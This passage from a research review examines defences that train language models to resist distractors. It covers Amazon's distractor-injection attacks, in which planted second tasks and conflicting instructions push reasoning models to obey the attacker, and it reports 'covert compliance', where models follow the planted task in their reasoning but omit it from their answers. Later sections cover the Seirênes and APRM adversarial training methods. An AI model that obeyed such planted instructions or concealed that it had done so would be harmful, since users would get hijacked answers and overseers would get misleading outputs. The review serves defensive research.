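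Zeng and colleagues credit the size and diversity of their data, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. Their scores on the original problems are a doubtful baseline, since GPT-4-Turbo scored 90.5% on those problems and did better when one distractor was added. Still, the gap between the two Mistral models is large enough to matter for anyone testing a defence. A study of distractor training needs a control group that gets the same amount of ordinary training.

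### Second tasks planted in the prompt

A team at Amazon tried the method on reasoning models, with a more aggressive kind of distractor. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, studied what happens when an attacker plants a second task in a prompt. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team.)

The main task comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives a model. The attacker can only add text to the user's message. This text contains a second task and an instruction that conflicts with the main task, such as an instruction to pick a particular option regardless of the question. The second tasks were problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition, programming problems, logic puzzles, bracket-matching exercises and short calculations.

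The attack reduced DeepSeek-R1's score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, from 89.2% to under 1% with each of the five kinds of second task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most robust model tested, fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%. Scores dropped most when the second task was at the end of the user's message, by 60.4 points on average, compared with 52.5 in the middle and 48.7 at the start.

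A merely confused model would still score about 25% by guessing among four options, so a score under 1% means the model must have been obeying the planted instruction. Planted instructions without a second task worked about as well, leaving Qwen-3-8B at 1.6% on the same questions. The study therefore measures obedience to an attacker at least as much as distraction. The blue trays come with no instruction, so ignoring them may be quite a different skill from resisting these attacks.

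Zhang and colleagues also found frequent "covert compliance", their term for responses that follow the planted task in the reasoning but leave it out of the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a classifier, gave this label to 75% of DeepSeek-R1's distracted responses, 42% of Qwen-3-8B's, and 30% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had far fewer distracted responses on most tasks.

This is a problem for anyone who sees only the final answer, but it is weaker evidence of deception. A multiple-choice answer or a pair of scores leaves little room to mention a second task, and at least one of the planted instructions told the model not to mention it, so leaving it out was part of following that instruction.

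### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Zhang and colleagues suspected that RLVR, the training on automatically checked answers used for many reasoning models, makes models more distractible. They compared versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, from just before and after its RLVR stage. They report in the text that RLVR raised clean accuracy and worsened the accuracy losses under distractors, but their table, as labelled, shows the opposite.

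| Condition | Labelled "with RLVR" (%) | Labelled "without RLVR" (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH, clean | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| MATH, average of five distractors | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Redux, clean | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| MMLU-Redux, average of five distractors | 8.9 | 2.0 |

The column labels are probably swapped. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B-DPO* (2024), the developer's page for the earlier version, gives MATH scores of 30.3 before RLVR and 32.5 after, which are the same two numbers reversed. The Amazon text also describes arithmetic and AIME distractors as especially harmful to the RLVR model on MMLU-Redux, which fits the scores in the column labelled "without".

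Ai2's figures confirm the swap only for the clean MATH scores, so the distractor scores could in principle be labeled correctly. As of January 2026, Zhang and colleagues had not posted a revision of their October 2025 paper, and the conflict remained uncorrected. Even with the columns switched, the finding comes from only one pair of models. That justifies testing other models before and after RLVR, but it is not enough to conclude that RLVR generally makes models easier to distract.

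### Building the training set

For their defence, Zhang and colleagues started with prompts from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. They inserted a second task into each prompt, varying its category and position. Three reasoning models (Qwen-3-30B Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4-reasoning) then answered each prompt three times.

GPT-OSS-120B judged every response by comparing it with a reference answer and checking for signs of distraction. Fully correct, undistracted responses became candidates for imitation, and completely wrong ones became the rejected responses in preference pairs. The team discarded prompts on which all the models succeeded, which left the distractors that had fooled at least one model. This filtering is the closest they come to finding the inner maximum in adversarial training.

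The team then filtered the responses by their reasoning. They used GPT-OSS-120B to estimate what percentage of the sentences in a response added a correct step, and what percentage it could trace to the question or justify as necessary for the answer. They dropped responses that scored below 20% on either measure and kept the 5,100 with the highest average scores for SFT. This is a crude form of step scoring, though the second measure does take relevance into account.

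For DPO, the preferred response had to beat the rejected one on faithfulness, correctness of steps, completeness and conciseness. Nine human annotators also judged each pair. The final set had 1,500 pairs, with 500 each for maths, coding and following instructions.

GPT-OSS-120B generated some of the responses, judged them and helped choose the final set, so the data may be biased towards its style. The human annotators checked only the preference pairs.

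### The two losses

SFT raises the probability of the correct response *y*₊ to a prompt *x* that contains a second task:

*L*_SFT = −E [ ln *p_θ*(*y*₊ | *x*) ]

DPO also uses the distracted response *y*₋, and compares the model in training with a frozen reference model:

*L*_DPO = −E [ ln σ( *β* ln( *p_θ*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *p*_ref(*y*₊ | *x*) ) − *β* ln( *p_θ*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *p*_ref(*y*₋ | *x*) ) ) ]

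The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly changes from the reference model affect the loss. The trained model and the reference model are identical at the start, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct response and halves that of the distracted one, the loss falls to 0.63 with a *β* of 0.1.

DPO rewards relative changes in probability, which may not be enough to fix a badly distracted model. Suppose a model ignores the second task 1% of the time and follows it 90% of the time. If training doubles the first rate and halves the second, the loss falls, but the model remains unreliable because it ignores the task only 2% of the time and still follows it 45% of the time.

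Zhang and colleagues tried SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO with the SFT model as the reference.

### What the training recovered

The table shows the results for Qwen-3-8B. The distractor scores are averages across AIME, programming and logic tasks, all inserted in the middle of the user's message. The scores before training were calculated from the changes the paper reports beside its results.

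| Test | Clean, before (%) | Distractors, before (%) | DPO only (%) | SFT only (%) | SFT then DPO (%) | Clean, after SFT then DPO (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 84.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 82.1 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 94.4 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 93.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 85.6 |
| BFCL V3 (tool use) | 55.6 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 53.4 |
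| JudgeLM (judging responses) | 71.2 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 69.2 |

The study's main result is a rise on MMLU-Redux from 4.5% to 57.8%. (The paper's conclusion calls this an "AIME score" that started at 4.9%, but AIME only supplied the distractors, and 4.9% is the score after DPO alone.) With distractors, the trained model still scores 24 points lower on MMLU-Redux than without them, 17 points lower on MATH-500, and 12 points lower on JudgeLM. Tool use was the only task on which performance recovered almost fully.

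Almost all of the gain came from SFT. Adding DPO afterwards raised accuracy by about 3 points on JudgeLM and 2 or less elsewhere. Across four models and five tests, DPO alone lowered accuracy under distractors in 12 of 20 cases. The paper describes these results as "the most modest gains", but accuracy fell by half a point on average. The DPO loss is relative, which may partly explain the poor results, but DPO also had less than a third as many examples as SFT, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two losses.

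Instruction following improved least, by under 10 points, and the reason is unclear. With programming tasks inserted as distractors, the fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B scored 43.1% on IFEval, about 42 points below its score without distractors, although the judge flagged only 12.8% of its answers as distracted. Its responses averaged about 13,000 tokens, three times their length without distractors, and some may have hit the 32,768-token limit before reaching an answer.

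The other three models gained less consistently. The table gives accuracy under distractors before training and after SFT followed by DPO.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (%) | MATH-500 (%) | IFEval (%) | BFCL V3 (%) | JudgeLM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7 → 60.6 | 42.8 → 89.1 | 28.3 → 33.3 | 31.1 → 46.4 | 3.1 → 32.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2 → 55.1 | 37.5 → 79.3 | 14.4 → 18.7 | 20.4 → 23.8 | 2.4 → 15.2 |
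| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2 → 39.0 | 77.9 → 81.7 | 16.7 → 18.9 | 19.9 → 22.6 | 5.2 → 3.1 |

(For DeepSeek-Llama-8B on IFEval, the paper prints 56.6% and a gain of 39.9 points. That figure is the sum of the scores for the three kinds of distractor. Their average is 18.9%, a gain of about 2 points.)

DeepSeek-Llama-8B is the clearest failure. After training, it scored 54.0% at judging responses on clean prompts but only 3.1% on prompts with a second task planted in them. The judge model still flagged between 82% and 94% of its answers as distracted. The same training brought Qwen-3-8B to 57.3% on this test, so success seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

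After fine-tuning, clean accuracy changed by less than 3 points in all but one case across the four models and five tests. The exception was Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which dropped 4 points on tool use, the only test on which all four models got worse. Some models also gave longer responses. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's responses to clean MMLU-Redux questions grew from about 2,200 tokens to 10,800, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

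### How new were the test distractors?

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on three kinds of distractor, all of which were among the five used in training. Their results therefore can't show whether the defence works against an unfamiliar kind of second task.

The training data probably included some of the exact distractors used in the test, too. The 2025 AIME competition has 30 problems, according to *AIME 2025*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests. If each category supplied a fifth of the 5,100 SFT examples, about 1,000 of them contained an AIME problem, or about 34 examples per problem. Zhang and colleagues don't describe splitting these problems between training and testing. Unless they did, nearly every AIME distractor in the test had appeared many times in the training data.

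Familiar wording could be an even easier cue. The templates for all five categories open with nearly the same request to solve something before the main task. A model could learn to skip whatever follows that phrase without working out what the question needs. It would then do well on this test but still make mistakes like subtracting the blue trays.

The team also tested the trained models only with distractors in the middle of the message, citing limited resources, although distractors at the end had done the most damage before training.

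The main tasks do give some evidence of wider learning. The final training data covered maths, coding and following instructions, but Qwen-3-8B also recovered most of its losses on knowledge questions, tool use and judging, so it had evidently learned something about planted tasks that carried over to other types of prompt. No control model was trained on the same kind of responses without distractors, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the distractors themselves. But accuracy without distractors hardly changed, so a general improvement in ability is an unlikely explanation.

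A stronger test would be to train on four categories and evaluate on the fifth, with new wording and with the second task at the end. It would also include distractors that contain no instructions, such as the irrelevant quantities that Yang and colleagues insert with precise control into their synthetic maths problems. One reason to expect weaker results is that SFT failed to make models robust in *Lost in the Noise*, whose distractors can arise without an attacker.

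## Training against an opponent that adapts

A fixed set of distractors becomes less useful as the solver learns. Suppose the blue trays lower a solver's success on the bakery problem from seven in eight attempts to three in eight. GRPO can train the solver on this mix of right and wrong attempts. Once the solver gets all eight right, every advantage is zero and the example no longer contributes to training.

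Adversarial fine-tuning avoids this problem because its min-max objective requires a new search for the worst distractor after every update. Two recent systems approximate that search by training an opponent alongside the model. In Seirênes, the opponent writes misleading hints for a solver, and in APRM it writes wrong steps for a process reward model.

Earlier work suggests that the benefit of an adapting opponent takes time to appear. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares three ways of collecting examples for a language-understanding model over 20 rounds. Annotators wrote ordinary examples, examples meant to fool a fixed model, or examples meant to fool a model that the researchers kept retraining. Ordinary examples gave the highest accuracy after the first four rounds, but examples written against the retrained model gave the highest by the end. The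 researchers also trained a stronger model on each collection. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary examples, 84.6% with examples written against the fixed model, and 85.8% with examples written against the retrained model. After 20 rounds, an adapting opponent had therefore added a modest 1.2 points over a fixed one.

### Three rounds of self-play

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, use one model in two roles. As the Adversary, the model reads a maths problem and writes a hint that looks useful but points towards a wrong answer. As the Reasoner, it solves the problem. The roles share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. (This team is separate from the Zhang teams at Alibaba and Amazon.)

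Each training problem goes through three rounds:

1. The Reasoner attempts the original problem eight times.
2. The Adversary writes two hints.
3. The Reasoner attempts the problem eight times with each hint.

A program checks all 24 answers against the known one, which stays the same because a hint doesn't change the problem. For the bakery problem, the Adversary might write, "Five of the trays are blue, so a natural first step is to find how many trays remain." The Adversary's prompt forbids giving the final answer or saying anything blatantly false, and suggests common mistakes to exploit, such as treating a special case as typical. The Reasoner's prompt presents the text as a hint that "might help you solve the question, or not".

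The model then learns from all three rounds. GRPO compares clean attempts with one another and hinted attempts only with others that had the same hint. The clean attempts keep ordinary problems in the training data.

Running 24 attempts per problem takes a lot of computation, so the system stops using a problem once the Reasoner has solved it every time, with and without hints. After 206 training steps, it had dropped 3,531 of the 6,853 problems in one model's training set, which the team estimates reduced training computation by a third. When the team gave the model these problems again without hints, it solved them 98.9% of the time. A similar rule that ignored the hinted attempts was less reliable, with a solve rate of 95.5% in the same check.

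### How the Adversary earns its reward

A hint's reward is the damage it does:

reward = clean success rate − success rate with the hint

If the Reasoner solves a problem in 7 of 8 clean attempts and 3 of 8 with the hint, the reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If it solves a harder problem in only 1 of 8 clean attempts, the reward is 1/8 − 0 = 0.125 even when every attempt with the hint fails.

A hint's reward cannot exceed the solver's clean success rate, so the largest rewards come from problems the solver can normally do. This limit is useful because a failure on a very hard problem is weak evidence of the hint's effect. If the reward were the failure rate with the hint, the hint on the harder problem would receive 1.0 and the hint on the easier one 0.625. Training would then most strongly reinforce hints on problems where the solver would have failed anyway.

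The reward is zero if the solver gets the problem right both with and without the hint. It is negative if the hint accidentally helps. For example, if the solver's success rate rises from 3 of 8 to 5 of 8, the reward is −0.25.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a useless hint leaves the true rate at 50%, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of 0.25, so the Adversary will often get a sizeable reward or penalty by chance. These errors should average out over thousands of problems, but any one reward is weak evidence that a hint worked.

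The Adversary learns by REINFORCE, which makes a hint more or less likely in proportion to its reward. GRPO would work poorly with only two hints per problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of their rewards, which removes the size of the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.45 would become advantages of +1 and −1, just as rewards of 0.50 and −0.50 would.

### Gains on problems without hints

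Zhang and colleagues first tested whether this training improves ordinary reasoning. They used seven maths benchmarks, including the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026, and gave the models no hints. The table shows average accuracy. DAPO and Dr.GRPO are variants of GRPO, which the team ran on the original problems with the same training budget as Seirênes.

| Model | Before (%) | DAPO (%) | Dr.GRPO (%) | Seirênes (%) |
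|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 17.4 | not reported | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.1 | not reported | 63.9 |

The 4B model gained 10.2 points, but standard reinforcement learning alone accounted for up to 5.9 of them, so the hints are better credited with the remaining 4.3. Measured the same way, the hints added 5.5 points for the 7B model and 3.8 for the 30B model, though a Dr.GRPO run might have reduced those gains too.

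Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains, because the 4B model improved on AIME 2026, which took place after all three models came out. Its score rose from 56.8% to 70.8%, compared with 64.9% after Dr.GRPO.

Extra attempts don't seem to explain the gain either. A separate 40-hour test on identical hardware compared DAPO with 8 clean attempts per problem, DAPO with 24, and Seirênes with its usual 8 clean and 16 hinted attempts. Seirênes improved fastest and finished highest. The comparison used only the 30 problems of AIME 2025, but it is the right control for the amount of practice.

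The team attributes the results to misleading hints, which expose shortcuts in the model's reasoning that it then learns to avoid. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learns nothing from more clean attempts at a problem it always solves, but a hint that causes a few failures makes the problem useful for training again. Both explanations fit the results, and the second doesn't require the model to have learned anything specific about distraction.

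### Fixed against evolving hints

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the opponent needed to learn by training the 4B model on two fixed sets of hints. The model itself generated one set before training, using the same Adversary prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated the other. Both sets improved average accuracy over training without hints, but neither matched Seirênes.

The team also recorded how much the hints lowered the solver's success at each of 206 training steps. They called a step a strong attack if average success was more than 5 points lower with hints than without. The table shows their percentages converted to numbers of steps.

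| Source of hints | Strong attacks, first 103 steps | Strong attacks, last 103 steps | Longest run of strong attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed set, written by the model itself | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Fixed set, written by Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Evolving Adversary | 19 | 21 | 11 |

The fixed hints became less effective, as expected, while the Adversary remained effective as the solver improved. Zhang and colleagues say its pressure strengthened, but the rise is only two steps. A run on the 7B model with about three times as much training is better evidence that the Adversary stays effective, because its hints were still lowering the solver's success at the end.

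Even the evolving hints were fairly mild on average. They lowered success by more than 3 points in 56% of steps and by more than 4 points in 35%, so the typical drop was between 3 and 4 points.

Staleness explains only part of the difference between the runs. The evolving hints produced about twice as many strong attacks as the model's own fixed hints in the first half of training, before the fixed ones had lost most of their effect. The evolving hints also gave the solver new text each time. A useful control would be an untrained Adversary that writes a new hint at every step. If it did as well as Seirênes, the benefit would come from variety, and training the opponent would be unnecessary.

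### What the hints look like

The trained Adversary usually starts with a sound observation and follows it with a bad inference. One problem asks for the minimum of *x*² + 16*y*² when 3*x* + 4*y* = 10. The hint suggests the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is a good choice, but applies it like this:

(3*x* + 4*y*)² ≤ (*x*² + 16*y*²)(3² + 4²)

The inequality is true and implies that the expression is at least 100/25 = 4, but the expression never gets that low. Its second term is (4*y*)², so the constraint should be read as 3 times *x* plus 1 times 4*y*. The last bracket should therefore be 3² + 1², which gives the correct minimum of 100/10 = 10. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint and answered 4. In its working, it calculated 2500/169, which is about 14.8, and wrote that this equals 4.

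Hints from the 4B Adversary lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average over seven benchmarks from 78.4% to 73.2%, and GPT-5.1's from 39.6% to 35.7%, so they also work on models that the Adversary never trained against. But the team didn't compare them with hints from the same 4B model before training, so the drop doesn't show how much the Adversary learned. GPT-5.1 probably ran with little or no extended reasoning, because it solved only 43.3% of AIME 2024 without hints, well below the 61.5% that the 4B model scored before Seirênes.

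These hints are bad advice, so the model must check an argument to resist them. "Five of the trays are blue" is instead an irrelevant fact. To ignore it, the model must decide which facts the question needs, and nothing in the prompt marks the sentence as suspect.

### Distractor sensitivity after the training

Zhang and colleagues measured distractor sensitivity with three tests, whose sources describe rather different kinds of distractor.

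*Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSMIR, a set of 500 GSM8K problems with one irrelevant sentence added to each. The added sentences stay close to the topic and contain misleading numbers or opinions. In one problem, the fact that Enrique sold 6 shirts is followed by a sentence saying he thinks selling an average of 7 a day would maximise profit. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 77.8% of the original problems and 55.2% of the altered ones.

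Jiang and colleagues also asked the model to point out the irrelevant sentence, and it succeeded up to 74.9% of the time. They report that the model could identify the sentence in 70% of the cases where it had caused a wrong answer, which would mean that the model can recognise irrelevant information and still be misled by it. But they count 538 such cases in a set of 500 problems, so the 70% figure is hard to interpret.

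MMLU-Perturb and OpenbookQA-Perturb add distracting context to multiple-choice questions. They build on a search method from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*. One language model writes a version of the question for each wrong answer, adding context meant to draw the solver towards it. A second model, the victim, then answers each version several times. The search discards versions that change the question's meaning or become too long, and keeps expanding the most promising of the rest, using this score:

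value = e^(2/*r*) / depth

Here *r* is the victim's success rate and depth is the number of rounds of additions so far. At the same depth, a version the victim solves 25% of the time scores 55 times as high as one it solves 50% of the time. A version the victim never solves goes directly into the final set. The search adapts to the victim, but the victim doesn't learn, and the finished questions form a fixed dataset.

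Gemini 3 Flash wrote the distractors for the Seirênes tests, so the wording may differ from the originals. The table shows how much the score of each version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell when the team added the distractors. Scaf-GRPO, SAGE and InT train models with helpful guidance, such as parts of a reference solution.

| Training | GSMIR | MMLU-Perturb | OpenbookQA-Perturb | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
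| None beyond the original model | 2.96 | 9.39 | 19.03 | 10.46 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 3.57 | 9.12 | 19.03 | 10.57 |
| SAGE | 4.34 | 7.54 | 19.62 | 10.50 |
| InT | 7.39 | 8.25 | 17.92 | 11.19 |
| Seirênes | 3.05 | 4.91 | 16.21 | 8.06 |

Seirênes reduced the average loss from 10.46 to 8.06. All of the improvement came from the multiple-choice tests. The loss nearly halved on MMLU-Perturb and fell by about 15% on OpenbookQA-Perturb, where it remained large.

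On GSMIR, the test most like the blue trays example, the loss went from 2.96 to 3.05 points. If the test kept its 500 problems, the difference of 0.09 points is less than half a problem, which is effectively no change. The original model had little room to improve, since it lost only about 3 points on the kind of sentence that had lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by more than 22. GSMIR may now be too easy to show whether the training helped.

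The pattern also fits the model's training. The method for the multiple-choice tests writes context that supports a particular wrong answer, much as the Adversary does, while the GSMIR method inserts an irrelevant fact. But this explanation is a guess, because there are only three tests and one is nearly saturated.

A more serious gap is that the table has no row for DAPO or Dr.GRPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning might also have made the model less distractible, so we can't tell how much of the 2.40-point improvement came from the Adversary. The other rows give some evidence that better maths doesn't automatically bring robustness, since InT had raised the model's average on the seven maths benchmarks to 53.3%, yet the model became slightly more distractible on average. But the methods in those rows are poor stand-ins for standard reinforcement learning because, as Zhang and colleagues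 point out, practice with helpful guidance may teach a model to trust whatever its prompt contains.

Seirênes also did best on MATH-Perturb, averaging 88.2% against 83.9% for the original model. MATH-Perturb changes the structure and numbers of competition problems, and it tests whether a model can adapt to a new problem, since everything in the changed version matters.

### An opponent for the process reward model

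*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to the scorer, in a method called APRM (adversarially trained PRM). A generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it to contain a mistake. The PRM then classifies the step as correct or incorrect. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and train on MATH problems, alternating every five updates.

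An automatic check decides whether the rewritten step is really wrong, and each player's reward depends on that result and the PRM's answer.

| Rewritten step | PRM's answer | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator loses a point whenever it fails to introduce a mistake, so it can't succeed by copying the original step. If it changes 12 × 6 = 72 to 12 × 6 = 62 and the PRM detects the error, the generator gets 0, which is better than leaving the step correct. The two rewards don't add up to the same total in every row, so this is a general-sum game, in which one player can gain without the other losing.

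Half of the PRM's training steps are correct ones from the reference solutions. The rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect the mistakes earlier versions made.

The generator's mistakes became subtler during training. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 1,000, it doubled all the faces, a misreading that is plausible only to someone who hasn't checked the question. After 3,000, it correctly found that the probability was 1/3 if the first roll was odd and 1/6 if it was even, but it weighted the two cases equally and got 1/4. The first roll has only a 1/3 chance of being odd, so the right answer is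 (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

*SPC*, a related method published at NeurIPS 2025, pits a "sneaky generator" against a critic that analyses each step. The winner of each contest gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one.

### The automatic correctness check

APRM needs no step labels, but it does need a reference solution for each training problem. It also relies heavily on what the ICML 2026 page for *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes as a fast set of mathematical checks that replaces a human or a large AI judge.

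The check first tests whether the rewritten step is close to the original. The new step must be between half and twice the length of the original, and no more than 35% of the text may change. Its meaning must also be similar, but not too similar, as measured by a small language model. The check then compares the two steps as formulas, evaluates them numerically where it can, and looks for illegal operations, broken theorem conditions, inconsistent units and variables that have changed meaning.

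Comparing a step with a single reference can mark a correct step as wrong because it differs from the reference. Suppose the reference step is 12 × 6 = 72 and the generator writes 10 × 6 = 60. The generator's step is true and could begin the same multiplication, but a comparison of formulas would count it as an error because it isn't equivalent to the reference.

The formal tests also can't catch mistakes that lie in the words, such as a wrong reason for a correct calculation, because the formula check gives no verdict when it can't extract a formula. Checking whether a theorem's conditions hold can be as hard as checking the proof. The trained PRM still missed such errors. For example, it accepted a solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced mistakes of this kind,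 but an unreliable check could also explain why the PRM missed them.

Another problem is that the paper's formula for combining the test results, as printed, appears to require every test to find a fault before a step counts as incorrect. By that rule, 12 × 6 = 62 would count as correct, because it breaks no theorem and confuses no units. The team presumably used a looser rule in practice. They report no comparison between the check's results and human labels, so the share of wrong training labels is unknown.

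### What the convergence theorem assumes

Two models that train against each other can go round in circles, each undoing the other's progress. To prevent this, Juneja and colleagues penalise each player for moving far from its starting model and give it a bonus for keeping its choices varied. They also use an algorithm called optimistic gradient descent-ascent, or OGDA:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ − *η*(2*F*(*z*ₜ) − *F*(*z*ₜ₋₁))

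Here *z* stands for both players' strategies, *η* for the learning rate, and *F* for the direction that worsens each player's own objective. Doubling the current direction and subtracting the previous one damps the circling.

The theorem promises that the players approach a unique Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and that the remaining distance shrinks at a steady exponential rate. It assumes that *F* is strongly monotone, meaning that for some positive *μ* and any two pairs of strategies *x* and *y*,

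⟨*F*(*x*) − *F*(*y*), *x* − *y*⟩ ≥ *μ*‖*x* − *y*‖²

Roughly, the combined pull on the players must lead them towards the same point wherever they start. The theorem also assumes that *F* changes smoothly and that the learning rate is small enough.

Juneja and colleagues argue that the penalties guarantee the first condition because they make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. In a general-sum game, this concavity isn't enough, because the condition also depends on how the two rewards interact. The penalties had coefficients of 0.01, while the rewards ranged from −1 to +1. In a simplified version of the game, where the generator chooses only how often to corrupt a step and the PRM only how often to accept one, the condition doesn't hold with penalties that small.

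The theorem also applies to strategies expressed as probability distributions, whereas training adjusts billions of weights, and the objective is not concave in those weights. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues write that they don't claim to find the equilibrium. The theorem is therefore a reason to try OGDA, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps.

One such experiment does support it. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, APRM averaged 84.7% on MATH500, JEEBench (a set of problems from India's engineering entrance exam) and OlympiadBench. Without the bonus for variety the average was 80.4%, and without OGDA it was 78.7%. With either safeguard removed, APRM did worse than ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained without an opponent on labels from a tree search, which averaged 81.3% on the same tests.

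### The gains, recomputed

In the main test, APRM guided four solvers through five maths benchmarks, with up to five candidates for each step. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest other PRM, and a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench. ICML accepted the paper in 2026, but the conference's page lists no figures, so these come from the 2025 version.

Several printed averages don't match the benchmark scores beside them. The table gives both versions, with the leads calculated before rounding.

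| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed (%) | ReST-MCTS, recomputed (%) | APRM, printed (%) | APRM, recomputed (%) | Recomputed lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

The average lead is 2.3 points, not 3.4, and the lead on JEEBench is 3.1 points, not 5.3. The 5.3 figure probably comes from OlympiadBench, where the lead is 5.2 points. OlympiadBench is also listed as the benchmark with the highest gains in an earlier draft quoted in the paper's appendix.

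The correction for Gemma-3-27B undermines one of the paper's arguments. Juneja and colleagues write that PRMs trained on fixed data can lose their value as solvers improve. As evidence, they report that ReST-MCTS scored 7.6 points lower on this solver than Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches over partial solutions by prompting alone. The recomputed averages put ReST-MCTS 2.2 points ahead.

The columns for AIME 2025 and AMC, another competition, also look swapped. AIME has 30 problems, so the score from one run should be a multiple of 3.33. The prompting methods' scores are multiples of 3.33 under the AMC heading but not under AIME. This doesn't affect the averages.

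On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, APRM scored 0.9 points lower than ReST-MCTS on average. All of its lead came from less familiar problems, which supports the claim that an adapting generator teaches the PRM about mistakes beyond its training set. The most direct test of that claim would compare APRM with a PRM trained on a fixed set of hard negatives. The paper reports a "Hard Neg." baseline for two of the solvers, which APRM beats by 3.3 and 5.6 points, but it doesn't describe how the team built that baseline.

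Having a solver judge its own solutions is much simpler than using APRM, and it came close to APRM for two of the four solvers. With self-judging, GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 2.3 points lower than with APRM, and Gemma-3-27B only 1.1 points lower. APRM's lead was larger for the other two solvers, at 5.2 and 7.6 points.

APRM also led ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points on SciBench, a set of university science problems. With Gemma-3-12B as the solver, however, Tree of Thoughts beat APRM by 47.6% to 43.2%. APRM's relative lead over ReST-MCTS with this solver is also oddly uniform, at between 3% and 4% in each of the ten subjects, although the scores range from about 10% to 78%.

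The largest gains came from reinforcement learning. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH with a reward for correct final answers, then again with PRM scores added. The model averaged 49.8% over the five maths benchmarks with the answer reward alone, 52.5% with ReST-MCTS added and 56.9% with APRM added. The added reward was the sum of the PRM's probabilities over all steps, so the model could increase it by padding solutions with extra steps. Accuracy still rose, perhaps because the answer reward kept the model from exploiting this too heavily, but the paper doesn't report how long the solutions became.

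### Distractors in the question

Juneja and colleagues did not test APRM with distractors in the question. The generator rewrites the steps, not the problem, and none of the benchmarks adds irrelevant information. The misread die problem is encouraging because a PRM can catch that mistake only by checking the question, which existing PRMs often fail to use. But it is one example of the generator's output, and Juneja and colleagues don't report whether the PRM caught the mistake.

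The automatic check may even reward the PRM for missing the blue-tray mistake. It counts a step as incorrect only if the step and the reference step share at least half of all the numbers, nouns and operators that appear in either. Suppose the reference step is "12 trays × 6 rolls = 72 rolls" and the generator writes "12 trays − 5 trays = 7 trays". The steps share little more than "12" and "trays", which is well under half. If the check labels every other step correct, the generator loses a point for writing the subtraction and the PRM gains one for accepting it.

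## Rewarding a model for finding the relevant information

A third design rewards the solver for its final answer and, separately, for picking out the relevant passage. It trains the solver on prompts that contain distractors, as adversarial fine-tuning does, and rewards part of the reasoning, as a PRM can.

### A forerunner from 2023

Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *RECKONING*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to recite only the facts that a question needs. For each question, an inner loop takes a few training steps on the supplied facts, so that the model's weights store them. An outer loop then shows the updated model the question alone and adjusts the starting weights to reduce two losses:

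loss = loss on the answer + loss on reciting the relevant facts

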